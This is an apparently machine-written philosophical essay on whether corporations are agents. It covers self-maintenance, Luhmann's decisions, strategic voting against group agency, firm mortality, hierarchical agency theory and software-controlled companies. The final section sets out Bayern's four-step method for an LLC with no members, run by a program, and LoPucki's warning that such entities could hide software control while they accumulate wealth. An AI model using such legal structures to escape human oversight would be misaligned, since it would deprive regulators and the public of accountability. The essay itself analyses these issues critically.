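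Some companies also survive without doing much to keep themselves going. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a kitten whose mother moves it closer to keep it warm. The kitten needs the warmth, but its mother does the acting. A subsidiary is in a similar position if its parent company pays off its debts without being asked. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports Fred Cummins's reply that an observer could treat the cats as a single system, in which case the source of the movement is inside it. Likewise, an investor might see one corporate group where a creditor of the subsidiary sees two companies. Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw the line differently for different purposes. If so, the boundary depends more on observers than the first condition seemed to imply.

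### Whose norms does it follow?

A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they are not actions, because they serve no norm of hers. Similarly, if a company keeps ordering castings six weeks early long after the foundry has become punctual, and nobody ever checks whether this helps, the orders come from the company but do not regulate anything.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system's most basic norms come from what it needs to continue. A company that cannot pay its debts will usually have to close or reorganise, so it has a reason to watch its cash regardless of its charter. When the pump company postpones buying a new machine because cash is low, it is correcting a deviation that could end the company.

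Companies sometimes act to end their own existence. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Revlon* in 1986, directors who decide to sell control of a company must try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available. The buyer may then merge the company into its own business. Directors can also recommend winding up a profitable company and paying out the proceeds. In these cases the board treats the company's survival as a means to someone else's benefit, which has no equivalent in a bacterium.

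Even so, companies may have norms of their own. People sometimes give up their lives for others, and we still consider them agents. *Defining Agency* allows a norm to originate outside a system as long as the system adopts it and acts on it. It also requires only that a system's adjustments help maintain some of its processes, which is true of most companies most of the time. But the duty to shareholders explains some corporate decisions that a drive to survive would not.

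### Does a company produce its own parts?

Varela himself rejected the idea that firms are autopoietic. Whitaker (1995), in a newsletter on the theory, quotes his view that it is "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components. Varela distinguished autopoiesis from autonomy, a broader category that includes any system whose interactions regenerate the network that gives rise to them. A firm could be autonomous without producing its own components, because relations such as instructions and agreements can keep it going. For example, a manager's instruction leads to a report, which leads to a revised instruction, and both rely on an understanding of who may instruct whom.

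The German sociologist Peter Hejl took a stricter view. According to Whitaker's summary, he argued that social systems do not maintain themselves at all, because they do not directly generate their own components. Existing members bring in new ones. Unlike the organs of a body, members can also belong to several social systems at once and can leave any of them. The pump company's fitter, for example, also sings in a choir and belongs to a union.

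The company produced him as a fitter only in a much weaker sense than a cell produces its membrane, which it builds out of simpler molecules. He could already use a spanner when the company hired him, and he learned to work on its presses over eighteen months of training. The company changed a person who already existed and who could take most of that training with him to a competitor.

### Decisions that produce decisions

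The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to avoid this difficulty by denying that people are the parts. In his general theory, social systems consist of communications. Tomczyk explains that a communication, for Luhmann, has three elements: some information, someone's uttering it, and someone's understanding it. In *Organization and Decision*, published in German in 2000, Luhmann applied the theory to organisations, which he took to consist of decisions that produce further decisions.

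The pump company's choice to buy a safety guard illustrates this. Once the board has decided on a guard, someone has to decide which model to buy, when to stop the press and whose budget will cover it. At each step, people take the earlier decisions as settled. The board accepted the engineer's conclusion without repeating his tests, and the buyer does not reconsider whether the press is dangerous. Luhmann calls this "uncertainty absorption", a term he took from James March and Herbert Simon. People pass on conclusions without all the evidence behind them, and others build on those conclusions as if they were facts.

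The company also decides who its members are, by hiring and dismissing people. Luhmann therefore placed human beings, with their bodies and private thoughts, in the organisation's environment. On his view an organisation still needs people, just as a cell needs nutrients from outside it.

This explains how the company can remain the same organisation while its staff changes. New employees take up the decisions their predecessors left. It also explains why the company has a fairly clear boundary, which includes the purchasing manager's order but not her choice of lunch.

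Mingers objects that Luhmann never adequately explains how one communication produces the next. According to Tomczyk, Mingers's complaint is that the theory leaves out how communications arise from the interactions of individual people. Suppose the board resolves in March to review the guard in September. The resolution gives the directors a reason to meet and a subject to discuss, but if none of them comes, there will be no review. The catalyst in the simulated cell turns substrate into links itself, whereas a decision only creates an occasion for another decision, which people then have to make.

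Radosavljevic (2008), in *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, takes a position between the two. He argues that firms are autopoietic in a space of communication, where their components are the firm-specific parts of each employee's communication. But he ties this social self-production to the physical self-production of the employees' bodies. Tomczyk reaches a similar conclusion about groups in general. She thinks that some can meet all three conditions of *Defining Agency* without being alive, but that their living members are directly responsible for meeting the second and third.

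### How much freedom can the parts have?

Whether a company renews itself may be partly a matter of degree. Maturana and Varela suggested in 1987 that organisms leave their components very little autonomy, whereas human societies leave theirs a great deal. Urrestarazu (2014) concludes from this in *Social Autopoiesis?* that the more freely an organisation's members can act, the less it can control its own operation. To become as autonomous as a living cell, it would have to restrict its members more than spontaneous human behaviour allows.

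The labour disputes at Firestone and Caterpillar and the revolt at OpenAI fit this argument, because in each case people could withhold their effort or leave. Companies can make this less likely through pay, rules and loyalty, but they cannot rule it out without taking away the freedom to quit.

Urrestarazu allows that some organisations might count as autopoietic if we regard them as made up of processes in which people are actors, though each case would need checking. This is close to Lewis-Martin's view, on which people fill positions in a system with its own requirements. For example, a house-painting business can survive its two founders if others take over the booking and the painting.

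Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what we count as a part. A company does not produce people, but it does renew the activities that keep it going, by hiring, training, earning and paying, and people carry out every step. It thus maintains itself to a considerable degree, though less than a cell does. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that a system that failed their conditions was an agent, whereas List's three conditions do not include self-maintenance.

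### How long do companies last?

If companies maintained themselves well, one might expect them to last. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues tested this in *The mortality of companies* (2015), using records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Many companies were still trading in 2009, so averaging only the completed lifespans would have given too low a figure. They therefore used survival analysis, which includes the years these companies had already lasted without assuming that they died in 2009.

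They found that the typical half-life of a listed company was about ten years in every sector, and that its chance of dying in a given year hardly depended on its age. If exactly half disappear every ten years, the share still alive after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/10), and a company's risk of disappearing in any one year is about 6.7 per cent. Of 1,000 companies, 500 would remain after ten years, 125 after thirty and about 31 after fifty.

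An adult human's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, as the body gets worse at repairing itself. Listed companies show no such ageing, which makes sense if they can replace worn-out machines and retiring staff indefinitely. They also don't seem to get better at surviving with experience. Companies in general may not follow the same pattern, because a company has usually survived for some time before it lists its shares, and studies of new private firms often find that the early years are the most dangerous.

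"Death" in these records often has little to do with a failure of upkeep. Geoffrey West, who worked on the study, reports in his book *Scale* (2017) that about 45 per cent of the listed companies that disappeared had merged or been bought, while only about 9 per cent had gone bankrupt or been liquidated. After a merger, the factory may still be running with most of its staff. The ten-year half-life therefore measures how long a company stays separate and listed, and many working organisations must last longer than that.

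### What happens when someone dies?

Lewis-Martin says that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died, because Jobs only filled a particular function there. He offers no data, and Apple is an easy case for him because Jobs had been ill for years and had handed over the role of chief executive to Tim Cook six weeks before he died in October 2011.

It is hard to measure how much a company depends on one person, because people often leave when a company is already in trouble. Economists therefore study deaths, which usually have nothing to do with how the business is doing. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide examined the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs in Norway, comparing their young firms with similar ones whose founders were still alive. The deaths reduced sales by about 60 per cent on average and employment by about 17 per cent, and made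 the firms less likely to survive. The damage lasted for years, affected firms that had begun to mature as well as very new ones, and was worse when the founder was highly skilled or educated.

In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish records of hospital stays to compare how the same firm performed when its chief executive was in hospital and when the same chief executive was at work. Firms became less profitable during the hospital stays, especially if they were growing or family-controlled. Stays by other senior managers had no similar effect.

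For ordinary employees, the largest study is Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022), which analysed 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. For several years after a death, the remaining workers' wages were higher on average, and they were more likely to stay. If a firm could immediately hire an equally good replacement, a death should not affect their wages, so the firms evidently valued people who already knew the work more than newcomers. The effect was stronger where few people outside the firm did the same job.

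When a worker died, the wages of colleagues in the same occupation rose, presumably because they could take over some of the work. But when a manager or highly skilled worker died, the wages of people in other occupations fell, which suggests that they had been more productive with that person there.

These findings do not support the idea that the people who hold positions in a firm are interchangeable. Even in an established firm, a worker's death can affect colleagues' pay for years. But the effects on the firm itself are worst when one person holds several essential roles, as founders of small companies often do.

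### Why losing one person differs from losing everyone

A large company is organised so that someone else can fill almost any vacancy. If the chief executive dies, the board can choose another the next day. In a three-person firm, a founder who dies may have been the only director, the main salesman and the person who would have hired a replacement.

With such arrangements, a company can eventually replace all its members. If a fifth of its employees leave each year, regardless of how long they have been there, about 11 per cent of the original staff will remain after ten years and about 1 per cent after twenty. The company can keep making pumps throughout, because at any time most of its employees know how and can teach the others.

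This does not mean the company could survive without people. Each replacement depends on the people who remain, who have to notice the vacancy, choose a candidate and teach the newcomer things that no manual contains. When Firestone and Caterpillar lost many experienced workers at once, they could hire others and keep production going, but the products got worse. If everyone left the pump company on the same day, its charter would still allow the shareholders to elect a board and start again. The new directors would have the presses and manuals, but would probably have to learn to make pumps much as a new company would.

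A company always needs some members, just as an animal always needs some cells, but the two get replacements from different places. An animal's skin cells divide to make new skin cells. When the fitter retires, the pump company has to find someone whom other people have raised and educated, and who is willing to take the job.

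## Is something so dependent on other agents an agent itself?

People do a company's thinking, carry out its decisions and train their own replacements. A sceptic might conclude from this that the only agents in a company are human beings. Realists about group agency think that some organisations are agents in their own right, however much they depend on their members.

### Do explanations need the company?

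List argues for realism on the grounds that we cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do unless we treat them as agents. He adds that if we have to credit something with a property to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

List supports the claim about groups by pointing to the social sciences. Economists usually model a firm as a single decision-maker, and political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. Business people reason in the same way. Managers at a rival firm who are thinking of cutting their prices ask whether the pump company will match the cut. They do not try to predict what each of its directors and sales staff will do, and usually could not.

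The step from explanation to reality applies a general view about science that philosophers call the naturalistic ontological attitude. On this view, we should judge what exists in an area by what the best theories of that area have to assume. Nobody can see an electromagnetic field, but physicists cannot explain how a radio works without one, so we have good reason to think that such fields exist. That reason is provisional because a better theory may replace the current one.

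A critic can reply that scientists often use assumptions they do not believe. An engineer may calculate the load on a bridge as if a lorry's whole weight acted at one point. The philosopher Lars Moen notes in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) that scholars of international relations commonly model countries as agents while usually denying that countries really are agents. List can answer that these assumptions are conveniences. The engineer could get a more accurate result by using the lorry's actual distribution of weight. List's argument therefore depends on whether we could always replace an explanation that mentions the company with one that mentions only its members, without losing anything.

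### Interpretation as the whole test

In *Groups as Agents*, Deborah Tollefsen (2015) also argues that we should treat certain groups as agents and hold them morally responsible. As an interpretivist, she holds that a company really has beliefs and goals if we can reliably make sense of its conduct by ascribing them to it.

The best evidence for her view is how people behave inside organisations. She argues that when members deliberate at work, they take up the organisation's point of view instead of their own. The pump company's purchasing manager may dislike a supplier, but she chooses between suppliers by asking what the company needs, given what it has promised its customers and what it can spend. A safety inspector who asks why a press has no guard wants the company's reason, and the directors' private opinions would not answer his question.

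Pettit calls Tollefsen's approach an alternative to his and List's, but a "broadly congenial" one. The difference matters when interpretation fails. In a passage that Moen quotes in *Redundant Group Agency*, Tollefsen accepts that if our best efforts to make sense of something fail, we have no reason to think it is a rational agent. List treats successful interpretation only as evidence of agency, so he could weigh a failure against other evidence. An argument that companies are hard to interpret is therefore a bigger problem for Tollefsen than for List.

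### The firm as a set of contracts

In their 1976 paper on the firm, Jensen and Meckling argued that economists were wrong to treat a firm as a decision-maker. They described it as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders and suppliers. In their view, asking what a firm wants is like asking what the wheat market wants. A firm's behavior results from many people pursuing their own ends under those contracts, much as the price of wheat results from many people buying and selling.

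The approach can explain a good deal. Suppose one woman owns and manages the whole pump company and is thinking of spending $100,000 of its money on a grander office. The office is worth only $80,000 to her, so she decides against it. She then sells 40 per cent of the shares. Now she goes ahead, because the office would cost her only $60,000 and the new shareholders would bear the rest. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares. We can explain all this by her wishes and the investors' expectations, without attributing any belief or goal to the company.

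This counts against List's claim that we need corporate agents, since a leading theory of the firm does without them. But the theory explains something different from what the rival's managers wanted to know. They could know how insiders divide the cost of an office and still not know whether the pump company will match a price cut. The company-level explanation can also help more with some questions than with others, as it did for prices between and within the American supermarket chains.

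The contractual view also has trouble explaining the nexus itself. The fitter, the bank and the foundry each have a contract with the company, not with one another, so the company is a party to the contracts and cannot simply be the set of them. This does not make it an agent, though, because even a shell company can be a party to contracts.

### A director who votes against what he believes

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects mainly to the realists' most striking example, the board that adopts a view none of its directors holds. Moen points out that this happens only if the directors vote sincerely, and they may have good reason not to.

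The pump company's three directors all oppose the safety guard, but honest votes under the premise-based procedure would commit the company to buying it. Suppose the directors know how the others will vote, and care more about the decision than about the reasons in the minutes. Director 2 believes that the guard works but thinks the danger is trivial. To stop the purchase, he votes that the guard does not work:

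| | Serious danger (P) | Guard works (Q) | Bearable cost (R) | Install (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Director 2 | No | No (believes yes) | Yes | |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Company | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The company now officially judges that the guard does not work, although two of its three directors think it does. An outsider who knew only that the guard had done well in tests would have predicted the opposite. To explain the judgment, we have to know what Director 2 wanted.

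Any of the directors could have blocked the guard alone. With honest votes, each premise would pass by two to one, so a director would only have to vote against one of the two premises she accepts. The six possible lies all produce the same decision, but they leave the company with different official views about the danger, the guard and the cost.

In game theory, people's choices are in equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only her own choice. Honest voting by all three directors is not an equilibrium, since each would prefer to lie and stop the purchase. It is an equilibrium for one director to lie while the other two vote honestly, because the liar would do worse by voting honestly and the other two already have the decision they want.

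Moen also describes cases in which a group denies something that every member believes. The three members of a political party all accept that greenhouse gases cause global warming. They will support cuts in emissions if they also find that cuts would not harm the economy or intolerably restrict liberty. One member thinks cuts would do neither. Another thinks they would harm the economy, and the third thinks they would restrict liberty too much. The two opponents could stop the policy by misreporting their views about the economy or liberty. But if they cannot be sure how the others will vote, they may vote against every premise to be safe, including the one about global warming. The party then denies that premise by two votes to one.

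List and Pettit require an agent's beliefs to be mostly true, given the evidence available to it. People make mistakes too, and Dennett allows for this if we can explain what misled them, such as poor light or a misleading clue. Moen replies that nothing in the party's surroundings was misleading. The evidence was plain, and all the members had understood it.

### Can a company make its members vote honestly?

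List and Pettit argued that groups have a kind of autonomy partly because two groups whose members hold the same opinions can reach different judgments by using different procedures. Moen thinks strategic voting removes this difference. In his example, a university committee will give tenure to a junior academic only if she is good at both research and teaching. One member thinks she is good at both, another only at research, and the third only at teaching.

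If the members care mainly about the decision, the two opponents will deny her tenure under either procedure, by voting against tenure itself or against one of the premises. If they care mainly about the premises, honest votes on the premises will give her tenure. Moen argues that a direct vote on tenure would also give it to her, because the two opponents would vote for it to get the committee to agree with the good opinion each has of her.

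The argument about members who care mainly about the premises is less convincing. If a member who thinks the candidate is a good researcher and a bad teacher votes for tenure, the committee adopts one of his two opinions. If he votes against, it might adopt both or neither, depending on which premise it then gives up, so he has no clear reason to lie. But the other half of the argument is enough to trouble realists. If the pump company's directors care mainly about the guard, they will not let the company buy one that they all oppose, and the company will never form the belief that none of them holds.

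No clever voting rule can prevent this. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule with at least three possible outcomes is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, and Dietrich and List later extended the result to votes on connected propositions. But a rule that someone could manipulate does no harm if nobody wants to manipulate it. List and Pettit therefore suggest choosing a procedure that suits what the members care about, or changing what they care about, for example by building a culture in which colleagues admire honest voting and disapprove of tactical voting.

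Moen answers that if the procedure merely suits the members' wishes, those wishes still determine the outcome. A culture of honesty could give the group control over its judgments, but only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval and get it for being honest. On the pump company's board, Director 2's colleagues are more likely to be grateful to him.

### The realist reply

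Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three ways of treating group agency as unreal. Some philosophers consider it a metaphor. Others think the attitudes we ascribe to a group belong to particular people who speak for it. Thomas Hobbes, for example, held that the voice of the majority counts as the voice of an assembly. Still others treat group agents as devices in a theory that could in principle do without them.

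Pettit argues, against Hobbes, that there may be no coherent majority view for the company to adopt, because the majorities for P, Q and R and the majority against S consist of different people. The directors then have to work out a position together, and it may match nobody's opinions. Moen accepts that this can happen, but thinks that each step still takes place in some director's mind and reflects what that director wants. He takes from Dennett a principle of parsimony, that we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to explain what it does. Talk of the company's beliefs would then be a useful fiction.

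Even if the directors' motives fully explain how the company came to judge that the guard does not work, that judgment may still explain what the company does next. Suppose a salesman offers the same guard for a second press, and this time all three directors would like one. If the company treats its earlier finding as settled, the purchasing staff will turn him away without asking the board. Anyone who had read the minutes could have predicted this, but someone who knew only what the directors wanted would have expected a sale.

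If the board simply votes again, Director 2 will now say that the guard works. The company will have reversed its view without new evidence, only because of what its directors want. Moen's objection is therefore strongest where a few people decide each question from scratch, and weaker where earlier decisions bind employees who took no part in them.

The airline whose analysts inflated their demand forecasts is a real case of misreporting. We need to know about the analysts to explain why the forecasts were wrong, but the pricing formula used those forecasts to set fares, whatever the analysts privately believed. Pettit and Frank Jackson have argued that explanations at different levels can complement each other in this way. Moen does not reject that idea in general, but he thinks the company-level explanation will often add nothing. His examples are constructed, so they do not show how often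 real boards vote tactically.

### Who turns a group into an agent?

On Pettit's account, a group becomes an agent when its members respond to the threat of inconsistency by making the group reason coherently. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because it seems the group must already be an agent to take that step.

He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two regular programmes. Two say yes, but two oppose dropping the first programme and two oppose dropping the second. No viewer has contradicted herself, and the group has no problem to solve, since a different pair forms each majority. One could say the same about the board. Unless the directors already count as a single agent, their conflicting majorities show only that they disagree.

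Pettit answers that the directors, unlike the viewers, share a purpose. Each director intends that they run the company together and intends to do her part because she believes that the others have similar intentions. All of this is common knowledge among them. These attitudes belong to individuals, so they do not presuppose a group agent. Townsend grants that the attitudes could explain why the directors feel pressure to be consistent, but denies that Pettit can explain how the group responds to that pressure. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as an agent depends partly on recognition by others.

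The puzzle is less serious for a corporation than for an informal group, because a corporation's founders can write the bylaws and file the charter as individuals before there is any company to act. But Townsend's suggestion about recognition still fits corporations well. The purchasing manager's signature commits the company because suppliers, banks and courts treat it as doing so. Once they hold the company to its word, its staff have to keep track of what it has promised and avoid contradicting it. Some people become trustworthy in a similar way, because others trust them first. But recognition cannot be enough to make a company an agent, since banks and courts recognise shell companies too.

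### Companies without experience

Another objection is that companies have no feelings or sensations, however honest their members are, and only mimic agency. *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper on the moral status of corporations, compares them on this ground to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave just like people but have no experiences.

In the paper, standard agents are agents with the same type of psychology and mental states as human beings. Its main argument is that corporations are not standard agents, because we owe standard agents an important kind of moral concern that we do not owe corporations.

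The claim about what we owe corporations is easy to support. If the pump company's shareholders wind up a profitable business because they want the cash, and the employees all find equally good jobs, hardly anyone would think there was a victim, whereas killing a healthy person for money would be murder. John Hasnas has pointed out another awkward consequence. If corporations are agents of the kind Pettit describes, and everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in choosing it, then it seems corporations should have the vote. Hasnas leaves open whether this refutes the theory or gives us a reason to extend the vote.

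*Zombies Incorporated* borrows its strategy from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought that common-sense beliefs are more likely to be true than extravagant philosophical theories. We can be more certain that a company lacks the moral standing of a human being than that any theory implying otherwise is true. The paper still argues for treating companies as responsible and showing them some moral concern, because this serves human interests and may lead companies to behave better.

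Many realists accept that companies have no experiences. List tentatively argued for this in a 2018 paper using integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness requires much tighter connections among a system's parts than exist among the people in an organisation. He still regards companies as agents, because his three conditions for agency do not include experience. The argument from moral concern works against philosophers who put corporations on a par with human beings, but not against List's claim that companies are agents in a thinner sense.

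To reject that as well, a critic has to show that nothing can have beliefs without having experiences, which is close to Velasquez's position. A realist can ask what the supposed imitation leaves out. The pump company can withdraw a valve that has failed too many tests without anyone feeling alarmed. If beliefs are states that respond to evidence and guide action, the company believes that the valve is unsafe.

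### Parts that can resign

A completely paralysed woman who runs a business by directing her assistants is plainly an agent, even though she depends on other agents for almost everything she does. Her case counts against the argument from dependence, on which a company is not an agent because everything it does consists of things that people do, and something that can act only through other agents is not an agent itself.

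Her thinking depends on her brain cells as completely as the company's depends on its directors, even though one might say that she does her own thinking while the directors do the company's for it. The important difference is that directors, unlike brain cells, have plans of their own and can resign.

Moen uses this difference to explain why his objection does not apply to people. He imagines Linda, who refuses to believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming because she does not want to consume less. She resembles the political party, but nobody inside her accepts the science and votes against it anyway. But the economists Richard Thaler and H. M. Shefrin have modelled a person as an organisation with one farsighted planner and several short-sighted "doers". Moen takes the strategies in such models to belong to the whole person. A realist might reply that this treats the planner as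 a useful fiction, as Moen treats the company. If psychologists found they could not explain people's behaviour without such inner agents, List's argument would give them a provisional reason to believe that these agents exist.

Cells can also work against the body they belong to. Cancer cells multiply at its expense, and a person with cancer is still an agent. But a director can find out how a company makes decisions and supply false information to get the decision they prefer, which a tumour cell cannot do to its host.

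That ability does not by itself remove the company's agency. If the directors always reported their views honestly and stayed in their jobs, the company's judgments could follow the evidence and guide its conduct, even though any director was free to lie or leave. None of List's three conditions requires an agent's parts to be incapable of having plans.

The more the directors misreport their views, the less well the company meets the conditions. Its judgments follow the evidence less closely, and an observer can predict less by treating it as an agent. This can vary by subject. The pump company may be quite reliable about which castings to order, where nobody gains by lying, but unreliable about whether to close its head office, where every director has something to lose.

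The difference also affects what kind of agent a company is. Unlike an animal, a company has to motivate its members and check that they have told the truth. It spends much of its money on wages and bonuses, which give people reasons to act for it, and on audits, which help others find out whether they have done so. Many of its goals are therefore about its own members, and a theory that treated it as a large animal would leave those goals out.

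### A theory of agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that we lack a good mathematical theory of agents that consist of other agents. He is interested in any system where it is useful to take the intentional stance towards at least two levels at once, such as a corporation and its employees.

Kulveit wants the theory to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. Jensen and Meckling's account of the firm would not meet this requirement, because it treats the members as agents but what they form together as a contract. A theory that met it could describe a fitter, his department, the company and a trade association of companies in the same terms.

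The theory also has to represent beliefs and goals at each level, and allow them to differ and conflict. Kulveit wants it to cover cases where the larger agent gains agency at the expense of the smaller ones, and cases where one level has goals about another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. He thinks that Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing a situation into an agent and its environment, are better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. He sees more promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action as ways of reducing the gap between what a system predicts and what it senses. Active inference represents everything as roughly the same kind of thing, a belief, and some versions let higher and lower levels influence each other.

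Kulveit compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it and few people expected mathematics to help. He wants a theory that could even define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He hopes to apply it to AI systems that have learned several competing aims, and to deciding what an AI system should do for a person whose wishes conflict with one another. The comparison shows what he is looking for, but it is not evidence that such a theory can be found.

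Richard Ngo took up a similar problem in a 2025 essay, *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*. He sketches a view of agents as coalitions of smaller agents, held together by procedures that give the members a reason to be honest about what they believe and want. Moen presents strategic behaviour as a reason to deny that groups are agents, but on Ngo's approach, dealing with it is part of being an agent.

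### Two players and a coin

A comment posted in reply to Kulveit's essay offers a small model that uses the same definition at every level. An agent makes a decision *d*, the world is in some state *w*, and a known process *G* turns the two into an outcome *o*, possibly with an element of chance. We can read intent into the agent's decision if there are some beliefs and preferences that would make it strictly better than every alternative. More precisely, the agent's decision has to be the only one that maximises

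E[*u*(*o*)], with *w* drawn from *ζ*(*d*) and *o* drawn from *G*(*d*, *w*).

Here *u* gives the value of each outcome, and *ζ*(*d*) gives the probabilities that the agent assigns to states of the world if it decides on *d*. To apply the definition to a group, we treat its members' decisions as one combined decision and count everyone outside the group as part of the world.

Suppose that two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Could player 1 have intended this? Imagine that she values a match at 1 and a mismatch at 0, and believes that player 2's choice will depend on hers:

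| Player 1's choice | What she expects player 2 to choose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Toss | Toss | 0.5 |

With these beliefs and preferences, tossing is her only best choice, so we can interpret it as intentional. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

When the players are treated as a pair, there are four possible outcomes, and if both players toss, each outcome has a one-in-four chance. The value of tossing is therefore the average of the four outcomes' values. That average cannot be higher than the value of the best outcome, which the pair could get for certain by choosing it directly. If all four outcomes are equally valuable, tossing is only as good as any other choice. No preferences make tossing the pair's single best decision, so the pair has no joint intent, even though each player can have an intent of her own.

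If both players choose heads, we can suppose that the pair values two heads at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Choosing heads together is then worth 1, while the expected value is 0.5 if one player tosses instead and 0.25 if both do. The players have nine possible pairs of choices, and we can attribute joint intent to them in only the four where neither tosses.

The definition is easy to satisfy. Two strangers who both happen to choose heads would count as having a joint intent. Player 1 counts as having an intent only because we gave her the odd belief that player 2 will respond to a choice he may not be able to see. The same problem arose with Dennett's lectern. We may be able to use the model to rule out joint agency, but we need something more, such as success in predicting new cases, to show that it is real.

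The comment itself calls the model extremely simplistic, and the model leaves out much of what Kulveit wants. In the model, a group can be uncertain only about what lies outside it, so it can never be unsure about its own members. A real board often does not know whether the fitter has tightened the bolts, or whether Director 2 believes what he has just voted for.

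## What happens when software takes over the people's part?

Suppose the pump company buys a program that forecasts demand and recommends how the board should vote. In the first year, the three directors argue about its recommendations. In the second, they approve every one without discussion. In the third, the shareholders ask why they are still paying for a board, and the main reason is that the law requires one.

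### The human director

Under section 155 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, every company must have at least one director who is a natural person. The others can be companies or firms. If a company breaks this rule, the government can order it to appoint a natural person within a set period of one to three months. The company and its officers commit an offence if they ignore the order. Parliament has also passed a stricter rule that would void the appointment of any non-human director unless regulations allowed it. By August 2026 the government had brought this rule into force only for limited purposes.

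Delaware requires every director to be human, but its law leaves room for software in other roles. It protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. A finance director can therefore give the board a forecast that a program wrote. A charter can also give some or all of the board's powers to another "person or persons", and that clause does not require them to be human.

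Both countries' rules ensure that a court has somebody to question or punish, but they do much less to ensure that a human being makes the decisions. British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment, and a Delaware director who never read what she approved would risk breaching her duty of care. However, few people have any reason to sue her while business is good.

### A company without members

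The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern found a way to avoid even this requirement by using a limited liability company (LLC) instead of a corporation. An LLC does not need a board, and its owners are called members. Most of its internal rules come from an operating agreement, a contract that the members can write largely as they like.

Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argued that such a contract can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. An ordinary contract might oblige a company to buy copper whenever the price falls below a certain figure. An operating agreement could equally oblige an LLC to do whatever a program's output indicates. His technique has four steps:

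1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement to govern what the LLC does.
3. The agreement provides that the LLC will take whatever actions the program determines, within any limits she sets.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC, not the program, is the legal person, but the program determines what the LLC does. Bayern (2019) concludes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that software can get basic legal personhood this way, or something very close to it. Bayern (2021) points out in *In the Company of Robots* that the program need not be sophisticated. An LLC whose program bought a lottery ticket every Monday would qualify.

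The fourth step is the weakest. Many American states dissolve an LLC after ninety consecutive days without members. Bayern thinks that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, argues that courts would not read the statutes that way, because legislators never meant to create companies without owners.

Bayern also has a version that avoids the problem of a company with no members. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company then has the other as its only member, and no human being belongs to either. A judge might still treat the arrangement as a sham. Practical obstacles include getting a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a human being who controls a company before they open an account for it.

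Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, called the possibility a threat to the human race. In *Algorithmic Entities*, he warned that such companies could hide that software controls them while they trade, accumulate wealth and do harm. American governments cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller. A single state cannot solve the problem by tightening its rules, because states compete for incorporation fees and a company can easily move to a more lenient state.

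Later events partly support LoPucki's argument. A 2021 law would have required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who owned and controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Britain, by contrast, began requiring directors to verify their identities in November 2025. LoPucki's argument shows that a government might fail to notice a company run by software, but not that software could run one well enough to be dangerous.

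### Decentralised organisations and legal personhood

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, leaves the judgments to people but automates some of the action. Its participants hold digital tokens and vote on proposals, and programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, carry out the result. A corporation's board needs staff to carry out its votes, but when a DAO's participants vote to make a payment, the program can transfer the money without anyone's help.

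Wyoming began allowing DAOs to register as LLCs in 2021. According to the law firm Dilendorf's *DAO Lawyers*, a DAO LLC is an LLC whose founding document states that it is a DAO. The state's ordinary LLC rules apply to anything the special rules don't cover. Under those ordinary rules, when a company loses its last member, that member or her legal representative has ninety days to bring in a new one, so registering as a DAO does not by itself create a company that can last without people.

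Courts have treated unregistered DAOs as groups of people. In 2023 a federal court in California held that Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, was an unincorporated association, and ordered it to pay about $644,000. In 2024 another judge on that court allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that Lido DAO was a general partnership. If it was, the investment firms that helped govern it could be personally liable for its debts.

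As of 2026, no major legal system treated an AI system as a legal person in its own right. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed a law to create that status. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. Fourie classes the legal agency of corporations as conventional and that of individual non-humans, such as AI systems or animals, as controversial. But he finds nothing in the formal concept of legal personhood that rules out legal agency for them.

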